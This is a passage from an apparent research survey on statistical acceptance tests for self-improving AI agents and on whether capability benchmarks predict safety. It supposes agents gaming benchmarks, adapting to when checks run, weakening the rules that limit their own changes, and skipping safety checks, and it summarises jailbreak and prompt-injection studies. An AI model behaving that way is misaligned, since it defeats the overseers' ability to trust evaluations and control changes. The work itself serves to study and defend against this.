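| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A test that is sound and complete for the time-limited score accepts all five updates, and the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with one. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of these checks.

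Moser and colleagues themselves raise the objection that these are worst cases. They do not claim that self-improvement is impossible or that nobody can build a useful acceptance test for a particular setting. The objection is convincing against the first theorem, because real loops have time limits and a variant that contains a copy of its own acceptance test is a very unusual program. A weaker version of this case is less unusual, since a variant that can only predict how it will be tested may still behave well on the test and differently elsewhere. The theorem does not show how often this would happen.

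The chain of updates is harder to dismiss. The example is artificial, and it shows only that such a decline is possible, not that it is likely. But nobody in it is trying to cheat on the test, and the conditions it relies on are common. For instance, a coding agent might come to give up early on long tasks because this leaves more time for short ones. If the benchmark cuts off long tasks anyway, the score rises even though the agent has lost an ability that its users may need.

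### When an agent can outgrow its test data

A learning system is useful if its performance on a finite sample carries over to new cases. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) start by asking under what conditions that performance still carries over when the system can also change how it learns.

What an automatic acceptance test can guarantee depends on the system's capacity. For systems that sort examples into two classes, capacity is the largest number of examples they could label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that separates points on a line using a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* has capacity *d* + 1. Suppose the system may raise the degree by one whenever that improves its score. With 100 examples, it can eventually reach degree 99 and fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.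 Even though each step improved the score, the final perfect score is no evidence of how the system will perform on new cases.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a self-modifying system keeps the ability to learn from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the combined capacity of all the versions it could become has a fixed limit. Limiting the capacity of each version is not enough, because all the versions together may still have unlimited capacity.

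They propose an acceptance test with two conditions, which they call Two-Gate. The variant must belong to a family of limited capacity that someone chose before looking at the validation data. It must also reduce the error on the validation data by more than 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth having, and ε allows for chance. It is roughly

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where K is the capacity limit, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted probability of a failure. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. Such a loop must also come to a stop. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, it can accept at most ten changes.

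The loop may use the same validation data for every decision because ε covers all members of the family at once, but this makes the required margin very large. For example, there are about 2^80,000 possible harnesses of 10,000 characters, so their capacity K is at most 80,000. With K set to 80,000 and 2,000 validation tasks, ε would be far above 100%, so no change could ever pass. The theorem explains what goes wrong when an agent has too much freedom, but it is not a practical test for an agent that can write arbitrary code.

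The guarantee also depends on the agent leaving the acceptance test alone. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that gains by changing itself may also gain by weakening the rule that limits those changes. Either someone outside the agent must protect the rule, or every change to the rule must itself satisfy the capacity limit. They do not claim to have solved this problem, which also applies to all the statistical tests below. Wu and colleagues, for example, place the evaluator, the test data and the record of past tests where the agent cannot rewrite them.

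### Three ways to accept a change that did not help

A false promotion is an accepted change that does not improve performance on the underlying distribution of tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources.

Picking the best of several variants tends to overstate the improvement, because part of the winner's score is usually luck. If eight variants are exactly as good as the incumbent and each one's results differ from the incumbent's on 10% of 2,000 tasks, the best of them will score about 1 percentage point higher than the incumbent on average.

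Repeated testing adds to the problem. If a test accepts a useless variant 5% of the time, a loop that tests one useless variant in each of 200 rounds will accept about ten of them. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of accepting even one useless variant in 200 tests to 5%, it allows each test an error rate of at most 0.025%.

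The third source is adaptation to the test set, which the Bonferroni correction does not address. Suppose an agent tries 50 small changes, none of which has any real effect. By luck, about 25 of them raise the score, by an average of 0.8 standard deviations. The agent combines these 25 into one variant. If their effects on the score add up, the variant will score about four standard deviations above the incumbent. That would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries if the variant had been chosen independently of the test set, so it would easily pass a test corrected for 51 comparisons. But the agent has only selected changes that happen to raise the score on this test set, and a new set of tasks would show no improvement.

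Using new tasks for every decision would remove this third source of error, but good tasks are expensive to make, so most loops reuse the same ones.

### REUSE: counting what the agent could have learned

Sun and colleagues propose a method called REUSE, which lets a loop use one test set for a whole run. Its central rule is that the agent learns only whether the test accepted a variant and, if so, which one, without seeing scores or results on individual tasks. The agent can still use other data, such as a separate development set, without restriction.

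This restriction makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned from the test set. Suppose the loop has reached round 100 and has accepted five variants, with eight candidates in each round. There are about 72 million ways to choose the five rounds and 8^5 ways to choose the winners, which gives about 2.3 trillion possible histories. The variants the agent produces next depend on the test set only through this history, so an ordinary statistical test would be valid for any one history fixed before the run. REUSE makes the test strict enough to hold for all the histories at once.

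Although 2.3 trillion is a large number, the required evidence grows only with its logarithm. It is about 2^41, compared with the 2^80,000 possible harnesses in the earlier example. The agent may be able to write any of those programs, but it has only about 41 bits of information from the test set to choose among them.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the test itself is simple. It runs the variant and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores those on which they do equally well. If the variant is no better, it should win at most about half of the remaining tasks, so a large majority of wins is evidence of a real improvement. The error allowed for one comparison in round *t*, after *p* promotions and with K candidates per round, is

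δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where α is the permitted error for the whole run and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the *p* earlier rounds that had a promotion. The terms in *t* deal with repeated testing, one factor of K deals with picking the best of several, and the rest deals with adaptation. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the entire run is a real improvement.

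The strictness of the test determines how small an improvement it can detect. Let *d* be the share of tasks on which the variant and the incumbent get different results, and let *n* be the number of tasks. The smallest gain that REUSE detects reliably is approximately

√(2dL / n), where L = ln(2/δ)

With 2,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, α = 0.05 and d = 0.1, δ in the first round is 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, and L is 7.15. The formula gives a threshold of about 2.7 percentage points. The two agents differ on about 200 tasks, so the variant has to win roughly 127 of them and lose 73. In round 100, after five promotions, L is 47.2 and the threshold is about 6.9 points, so the variant has to win roughly 169 and lose 31. If the loop had new tasks in every round, it would not need to allow for past decisions, and the threshold in round 100 would be about 3.9 points.

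| Tasks in the test set | Threshold in round 1 | Threshold in round 100, after five promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.5 points | out of reach |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |

(Two agents that differ on 10% of tasks cannot be more than 10 points apart, which is why the threshold for 200 tasks is eventually out of reach.)

The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each variant on at most 200 tasks. At the same price per task, testing one variant on 2,000 tasks would cost nearly $12,000, more than half the cost of the whole run. Such guarantees are therefore realistic today mainly where tests are cheap.

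Sun and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than the rising threshold, at least within a broad class of tests that accept a variant when its standardised gain exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. If the threshold grows too slowly, an agent that sees only the test's decisions can collect lucky changes, as in the example of the 50 useless ones, and eventually get a worthless combination accepted. The proof uses scores that can take many values, so it does not directly cover tests on pass-or-fail tasks.

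### Seventy-five false promotions and almost the same result

Sun and colleagues tried the method on a problem where testing takes very little computation. The Covertype data describe patches of forest by their elevation, soil and similar features, and the task was to recognise one type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a program that learns this task. The researchers ran every method 30 times. To find out which promotions were real improvements, they checked each one on 50,000 examples withheld from every method.

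The simplest method always promotes the candidate with the largest gain. With a test set of 2,000 examples, it made 390 promotions, of which 75 were false. REUSE made 97, and none were false. Yet the final programs' true accuracy improved by almost the same amount, on average 7.04 percentage points with the simple method and 7.02 with REUSE. With 10,000 examples, the simple method made 71 false promotions and REUSE again made none, and both gained 7.19 points.

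The false promotions did very little damage to accuracy. The worst one lowered it by 0.89 points, and the simple method also made more than 300 real improvements, which easily made up for the losses. Someone who cares only about final accuracy on this problem has little reason to use REUSE.

The reason to avoid false promotions is stronger if each change carries some risk. A false promotion still alters the agent and may affect qualities that the benchmark does not measure. REUSE reached the same accuracy with about three changes per run instead of thirteen, so a person reviewing the changes would have much less to read, and each change would have brought some benefit.

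Much of REUSE's advantage over other statistical tests may come from having plenty of data besides the test set. A method with a Bonferroni correction also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it gained only 2.35 points, which Sun and colleagues present as a sign that it is too cautious. However, REUSE first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and sent only the promising ones to the test set, about four per run in a follow-up experiment. The other methods did not screen this way. When Sun and colleagues tried a version of REUSE that used the test set in every round, it made only about one promotion per run.

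The experiment also shows how much weaker a guarantee is than an estimate. REUSE can use the test set alone to calculate a lower limit on the total improvement. For the runs with 2,000 examples, the better of its two limits averaged 3.10 points, less than half of the 7.02 points the programs actually gained.

### Other error budgets

Researchers have proposed several other acceptance tests of this kind, with different guarantees and different assumptions about the test data.

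*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and looks only at tasks on which the variant and the incumbent get different results. The stake grows by half when the variant wins and shrinks by half when it loses. The test accepts the variant if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins with no losses or ten wins with one loss. If the variant is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Such tests are called anytime-valid because the loop can check the result after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

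PACE limits the error for each decision, so a long run can still contain several false promotions. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reusing the same tasks as a question for experiments. The test can also miss real improvements. With these stakes, a variant has to win about 63% of the tasks on which the two agents differ before the stake tends to grow, so a variant that wins 58% will usually fail even though it is better than the incumbent.

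ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that revised their own instructions for school mathematics problems. One experiment contained a single valuable change among many useless ones. PACE accepted only the valuable change. A simpler loop accepted any change that raised the score, and 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted were not real improvements. In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find. The simple loop still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which at least 72% were not real improvements, and the weakest model's score fell by 4.9 percentage points. PACE accepted almost no changes, and the model's score stayed the same. The experiments were small, with 40 test problems and five runs for each setting.

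Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) limits the chance of making even one false promotion in a whole run. It divides the permitted error among successive attempts, with 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.05% for the tenth, for example. Each attempt also needs a fresh sample of test cases, drawn after the variant is final. In a simulated loop that adjusted a numerical method, 76.5% of runs without an acceptance test included at least one false promotion. SGM made none in 2,000 runs and ended with slightly better results, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler test with a fixed 5% error per decision did just as well with fewer evaluations than SGM. In a second setting, the loop made no false promotions even without a test, so SGM increased the number of evaluations without any benefit.

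SGM's acceptance test becomes much harder to pass as a run continues. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the test had a 29% chance of detecting a certain modest improvement at an error level of 5%, but only a 5% chance at the level allowed for the tenth attempt. They also show that if the evidence available in each attempt has a fixed limit of a certain kind, the expected number of changes the loop will ever accept is finite.

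Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, combines the two ideas. The agent may change only its harness and a small add-on that steers the model, and every accepted change comes with a certificate that an auditor can check against a fixed error budget. On 52 programming tasks, the system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, though the choice of model mattered more. Sengupta notes that a test like this can only select among things the underlying model can already do. According to Wu and colleagues, the system's individual statistical parts are well established, but no one has proved that they remain safe together when the agent's own changes alter the data.

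A more permissive approach tolerates some mistakes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a test called TRUST that limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. They compared it with the other methods on three benchmarks, using two language models that revised their own harnesses over 30 rounds. When the loop accepted any increase in the score, 45.59% of the accepted changes were not improvements, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. SGM accepted only three changes across all runs, so in most settings the agent did not improve. PACE made few mistakes but improved the agent somewhat less than TRUST did.

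These results are better than what TRUST guarantees. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used, it guarantees only that, in expectation, at most 30% of accepted changes will lower performance by 10 percentage points or more. The guarantee also depends on a parameter for how much repeated use of the test data can distort the results, and Gao and colleagues do not offer a way to determine that parameter's exact value from data.

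| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the test data |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | A useless variant has at most a 5% chance of acceptance | Valid for each decision; does not cover adaptation over a run |
| SGM | At most a 5% chance of any false promotion in a run | Fresh sample for each attempt |
| REUSE | At most a 5% chance of any false promotion in a run | One test set for the whole run; the agent learns only the decisions |
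| TRUST | The expected share of seriously harmful changes among those accepted is at most 30% | Tasks may repeat; the resulting distortion stays below an assumed limit |

(The percentages are the settings in the experiments, and users can choose others.)

Another option is a sealed audit, an evaluation whose contents and results stay hidden from the agent. Wu and colleagues used one at the end of a small experiment. They trained an image classifier, accepted one update and rejected a second, and only then opened a set of 12,804 images that they had not used in either decision. The audit confirmed the accepted update, which had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%. The rejected update had looked 0.43 points better during development but was only 0.04 points better in the audit.

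An audit like this gives a clean result because nobody uses it to decide what happens next. If a loop runs it in every round, even a bare "accept" or "reject" gives the agent some information about the audit's contents. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier proposals for overlooking this leak, which REUSE counts.

### How much do reused benchmarks overfit in practice?

The theory allows for an agent that exploits every hint it gets from the test set. Ordinary researchers have used the same public benchmarks for years, and the damage seems to be smaller than the theory permits. Sun and colleagues cite three studies in support. In 2019, Recht and colleagues examined how well image classifiers developed on the ImageNet benchmark generalise, and Roelofs and colleagues published a broad analysis of overfitting in machine learning. A 2026 study by Bertran, Roth and Wu is the closest of the three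 to self-improvement because it covers AI agents that do machine learning research.

The title of that study, *What fits (into few tokens) doesn't overfit*, points to one likely reason. There are few short descriptions, so a change with a short description can encode little about the quirks of a particular test set. This is similar to the counting argument behind REUSE, except that it limits the complexity of the change instead of the information the agent receives.

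The Covertype experiment supports the milder view. After 200 rounds with the same 2,000 examples, the simplest method's test score overstated its total improvement by only 0.43 points out of about 7, and with 10,000 examples by 0.15 points. Gao and colleagues' comparison also supports this view. The loop that accepted any increase gained about 23.6 points on average, close to TRUST's 24.8, even though almost half of the changes it accepted were not improvements.

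But the results depend heavily on the stage of the run, which the averages don't show. When many real improvements remain, a loop without a strict test finds most of them, and these outweigh its mistakes. ZayxShawn's second experiment shows that when few remain, such a loop keeps changing the agent without good reason and may make it worse. A successful run is likely to move from the first situation to the second as it uses up the easy gains. Strict tests also have the least power at that point, because their thresholds rise with every round and every promotion.

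Evidence from human researchers also may not carry over to a loop that tests thousands of variants. People usually choose changes they have some reason to think will help, while an automated search can try many arbitrary ones. If the search receives detailed results for each task, it has far more information to exploit than the decisions REUSE would give it.

### The tests certify whatever the benchmark scores

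All these methods take the score as given. If the score comes from a coding benchmark, an agent can become less safe with every accepted change while the guarantee still holds. Wu and colleagues say that an error budget cannot fix an objective that leaves out what matters. Sun and colleagues mention safety only as a second quantity that future versions might control.

The mathematics allows a safety score to be added. Few changes will make an agent safer, though, so in most rounds the aim would be to show that a variant is no less safe than the incumbent. No finite test can show that two agents are exactly equally safe, so the test has to tolerate some small loss, as TRUST does for performance. These losses can add up. If each accepted change can lower the safety score by up to 1 point, ten accepted changes can lower it by up to 10. Wu and colleagues note that statisticians have studied the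 same problem, which they call bio-creep, in medical software that receives repeated updates. Comparing each variant with the first agent as well as with the incumbent would limit the total loss.

Changes in the rate of rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose the incumbent takes a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a variant does so in 2 of every 1,000. On a test set of 2,000 tasks, we would expect two incidents from the incumbent and four from the variant. But an agent with the incumbent's failure rate would produce four or more about one time in seven, so four incidents would be weak evidence that the rate had changed. By the formula for REUSE, certifying a reduction from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 43,000 tasks in the first round, and more in each later round.

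## Studies across models: do more capable systems test as safer?

Certifying the safety of every variant takes more test tasks than most self-improvement loops can run. If safety rose with the capability score, an operator could treat a rising score as at least indirect evidence of safety. Several research groups have looked for this link by running many existing models on both capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks, which score behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. The models come from different developers and did not improve themselves, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about self-improvement. But they cover dozens of models and reveal a good deal about what safety benchmarks measure.

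### Reducing capability to one number

Much of the later work starts from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions. The results below are for the chat models.

They first collected the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with a wide spread of scores would not dominate. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that differs most from model to model:

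capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each *z* is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the sample, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

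The last step compares the models' order on capability with their order on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give +1 and opposite orders give −1. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, ρ is 0.8. Ren and colleagues arranged all safety scores so that higher means safer. Two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and the researchers called anything below 0.4 low.

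| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | +0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | +0.29 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to make a model break its rules | −0.28 to −0.43 |
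| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. Whether more capable models test as safer therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of safety benchmark.

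### What a high or a low correlation can mean

A high correlation between capability and safety scores may mean that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can tell which actions people consider wrong. A more knowledgeable model will do better at this, but it may still take those actions.

In some cases the formula for the score shows where the capability comes in. Researchers often use the Brier score to measure calibration, which means that a model claiming 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues split the score into two parts:

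Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence, and a lower Brier score is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the second appears better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on calibration error.

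A high correlation can also be good news. If a benchmark measures a real safety property, more capable models probably have more of it, and Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should then work on something else. The correlation is not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right, so someone has to look at the tasks and decide whether doing well on them would prevent any harm.

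A low correlation with capability shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. A negative correlation doesn't necessarily reflect behaviour either. WMDP follows the inability argument by testing dangerous knowledge and counting each correct answer against the model, so a model that knows more about everything will almost inevitably score worse.

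The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often tracked capability benchmarks more closely than they tracked one another. One example is accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must decide which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model. The main results were similar for models from before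 and after October 2024.

### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

Most of these benchmarks test a model's answers to questions, whereas a self-improvement loop produces agents that act. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks and measures how much of them it carries out. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few for a useful comparison.

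The researchers tested whether the other three scores carry information beyond how much a model knows, which they measured with two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on each safety score and on an outcome such as task success, and for each ranking calculated the rank that a model's knowledge alone would predict. They then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. A positive correlation means that models that test as safer than their knowledge predicts also tend to do better on the outcome than their knowledge predicts.

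| | Success at customer-service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, adjusted for knowledge | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted for knowledge | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted for knowledge | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

(The R-Judge figures use the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognises as harmless.)

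A self-improvement loop selects for scores like task success, so the left column matters most here. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues detected no association between task success and any of the three safety scores. This is weak evidence that no association exists, because with 18 models the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was about 0.62 or more. For AgentHarm, the plausible range for the correlation ran from −0.79 to +0.23, so task success could conflict severely with safety or slightly benefit it.

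The one large association, +0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, is weak evidence about safety in general because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. It does suggest that AgentHarm measures such compliance reasonably consistently. The plausible range is wide even here, from +0.17 to +0.97, and two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the range would have included zero. AgentHarm also counts a harmful task as safe if the agent tries and fails, so an agent's safety score could fall just because the agent became more competent.

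The audit also shows how small samples can mislead. Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A small sample may also explain the correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks. It shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40, although that change could itself be due to chance.

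R-Judge would also be a dangerous benchmark to optimise. Its official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge that share is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A self-improvement loop that selected for this score could start by learning to label every record unsafe.

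### Benchmarks that contradict one another

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no agreement among the rankings. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, was 0.10. If safety were one quality, the benchmarks would have ranked the models in roughly the same order.

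Individual models' results differed widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored only 4% on AgentHarm's measure of harmful behaviour, but every AgentDojo attack against it succeeded. Grok 4.20 had the worst AgentHarm result, 74%, and the best AgentDojo result, 40%. It also did worst on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet performance targets. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on ODCV-Bench but, like GPT-5.4, failed every AgentDojo test.

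There are reasons to discount the exact figure. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranks them. On AgentHarm, the leading models were only one or two tasks apart out of 50. A 100% success rate for injected instructions is also surprisingly high. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attackers in a public competition succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model, although the attacks and conditions were different. Still, the reversals for models such as Grok 4.20 are too large to be noise. The competition's organisers also concluded that resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

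Some disagreement is to be expected, because resisting an attacker and refusing a harmful user are different abilities. Some safety goals also conflict. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. They also found that a shared grading method predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. So capability and safety scores may correlate partly because both tests used multiple-choice questions.

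Most safety benchmarks also count failures without distinguishing how severe they are. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of cases that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 170 test only for risks that their designers already knew about. Suppose a weak agent fails 10% of safety tests by sending an unnecessary message, and a strong one fails 5% by deleting a customer's records. Judged by failure rate, the strong agent would appear twice as safe, even though its failures do more harm.

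Pass rates also don't reflect how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues took Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on test requests, 97.8% for self-harm and 84.8% for sexual content, and combined them with estimates of how common such requests are in real conversations. The results imply that a million user requests would include about 11 unrefused ones about self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. The number of failures differs by a factor of about 800, although the failure rates differ by only a factor of seven. Neither the rates nor the counts measure which type of failure does more harm.

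### Four generations of Gemma

Comparing successive models from one developer is somewhat closer to following a lineage. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked four generations of Google's Gemma models. A program evolved jailbreak prompts against each model and kept the most effective one for each of up to 288 combinations of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Another language model judged whether the target had complied by producing harmful content. Mitra repeated the procedure three times per model.

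On average, 21.3% of attacks succeeded against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Plain harmful requests, without evolved tricks, followed a similar order, succeeding 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% of the time. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but with three runs per model even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.10, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. A larger judge model confirmed only 74% of a sample of the responses judged harmful.

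The study can't show why attacks became more successful and then less so. The models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, Gemma 3 was the first that could process images, and the training methods may also have changed. But the study does include a newer, larger model that was probably easier to attack than its predecessor, a weakness corrected in the next generation.

The changes also varied by type of attack. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% of the time against Gemma 4, while misinformation attacks still succeeded 53% of the time against Gemma 4. Attacks evolved against one generation rarely produced harmful content from another. Those from other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only about 5% to 7% of the time, so testing it only with those attacks would have missed most of its weaknesses. The same could happen in a self-improvement loop that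 checks each variant only for its ancestors' failures.

### Why a correlation across models does not carry over to a lineage

A strong positive correlation between capability and safety across models would not show that a loop makes an agent safer by raising its score, even if it came from a large study with excellent safety tests and none of these difficulties. Such a study would compare agents built by different people, whereas the loop's operator wants to know what happens when one agent changes.

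Safety scores can rise with capability across developers but fall as any one developer's system improves itself. Suppose three developers have agents that solve 30%, 50% and 70% of coding tasks and resist 70%, 80% and 90% of attacks, respectively. Both scores rise together because better-funded developers do more work on both capability and safety. Within each developer's self-improvement loop, however, resistance falls 5 points for every 10 points gained on coding, because the successful variants skip checks. Someone relying on the comparison across developers would expect the weakest agent to resist 80% of attacks once it has improved from 30% to 50% on coding, but it would resist only 60%.

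Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A milder form, in which the relation disappears, occurs in real safety data. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher scores on knowledge questions went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). The paper then subtracted each model's average and each language's average. The remaining differences show whether a model is safer in the languages where it is unusually knowledgeable, and their correlation was −0.03.

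Wang and colleagues calculated separate correlations between knowledge and safety for each developer with at least four models in their expanded sample:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
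| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

These numbers are very uncertain. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so Mistral's perfect reversal would occur by chance once in 24 tries. Still, the numbers don't support a single relation that holds for every developer. More recent models show little safety benefit from capability, even within a family. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

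Even a developer's series of models differs from the successive versions in a self-improvement loop. People train each new model, usually add safety training, and decide whether to release it. Studies across models therefore include only systems that somebody considered fit for release, while a loop may build on any variant that passes its acceptance test. The loop also selects for the score being studied, and a correlation that held before selection can disappear afterward, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

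A more basic difference is that many loops change only the harness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about hypothetical situations are a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do. The agent receives long, messy input instead of a short description, and it can act through tools and see the results. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary, but the problem is already clear for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents all used the same language model. A safety questionnaire given directly to that model would have produced the same result for every variant, however the agents had changed their own code.

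### The data that would settle it

To find out whether safety changes with the benchmark score along a lineage, researchers would have to measure both in every variant, including the rejected ones, and compare each variant with its parent. They would need to run the safety tests on the whole agent with its tools, and hide the results from the agent and the selection process.

Researchers would also need a control group. They could start twenty self-improvement loops from the same agent, with ten selecting variants by benchmark score and ten choosing at random among variants that work. If safety fell equally in both groups, the cause would be the accumulation of changes rather than selection for the score. Several loops are necessary because variants in one lineage share most of their code, so they are not independent observations. Even if the pairs of parent and child were independent, researchers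 would need about 85 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for a correlation of −0.2. Averaging over loops might also hide the worst cases. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that average performance can improve while a few lineages deteriorate badly.

Nobody seems to have published such a data set. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) noted that no benchmark tracked safety over a long series of changes, and a year later Li and colleagues still described agent benchmarks as snapshots. Some experiments, including *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), do compare an agent's safety before and after it changes itself.

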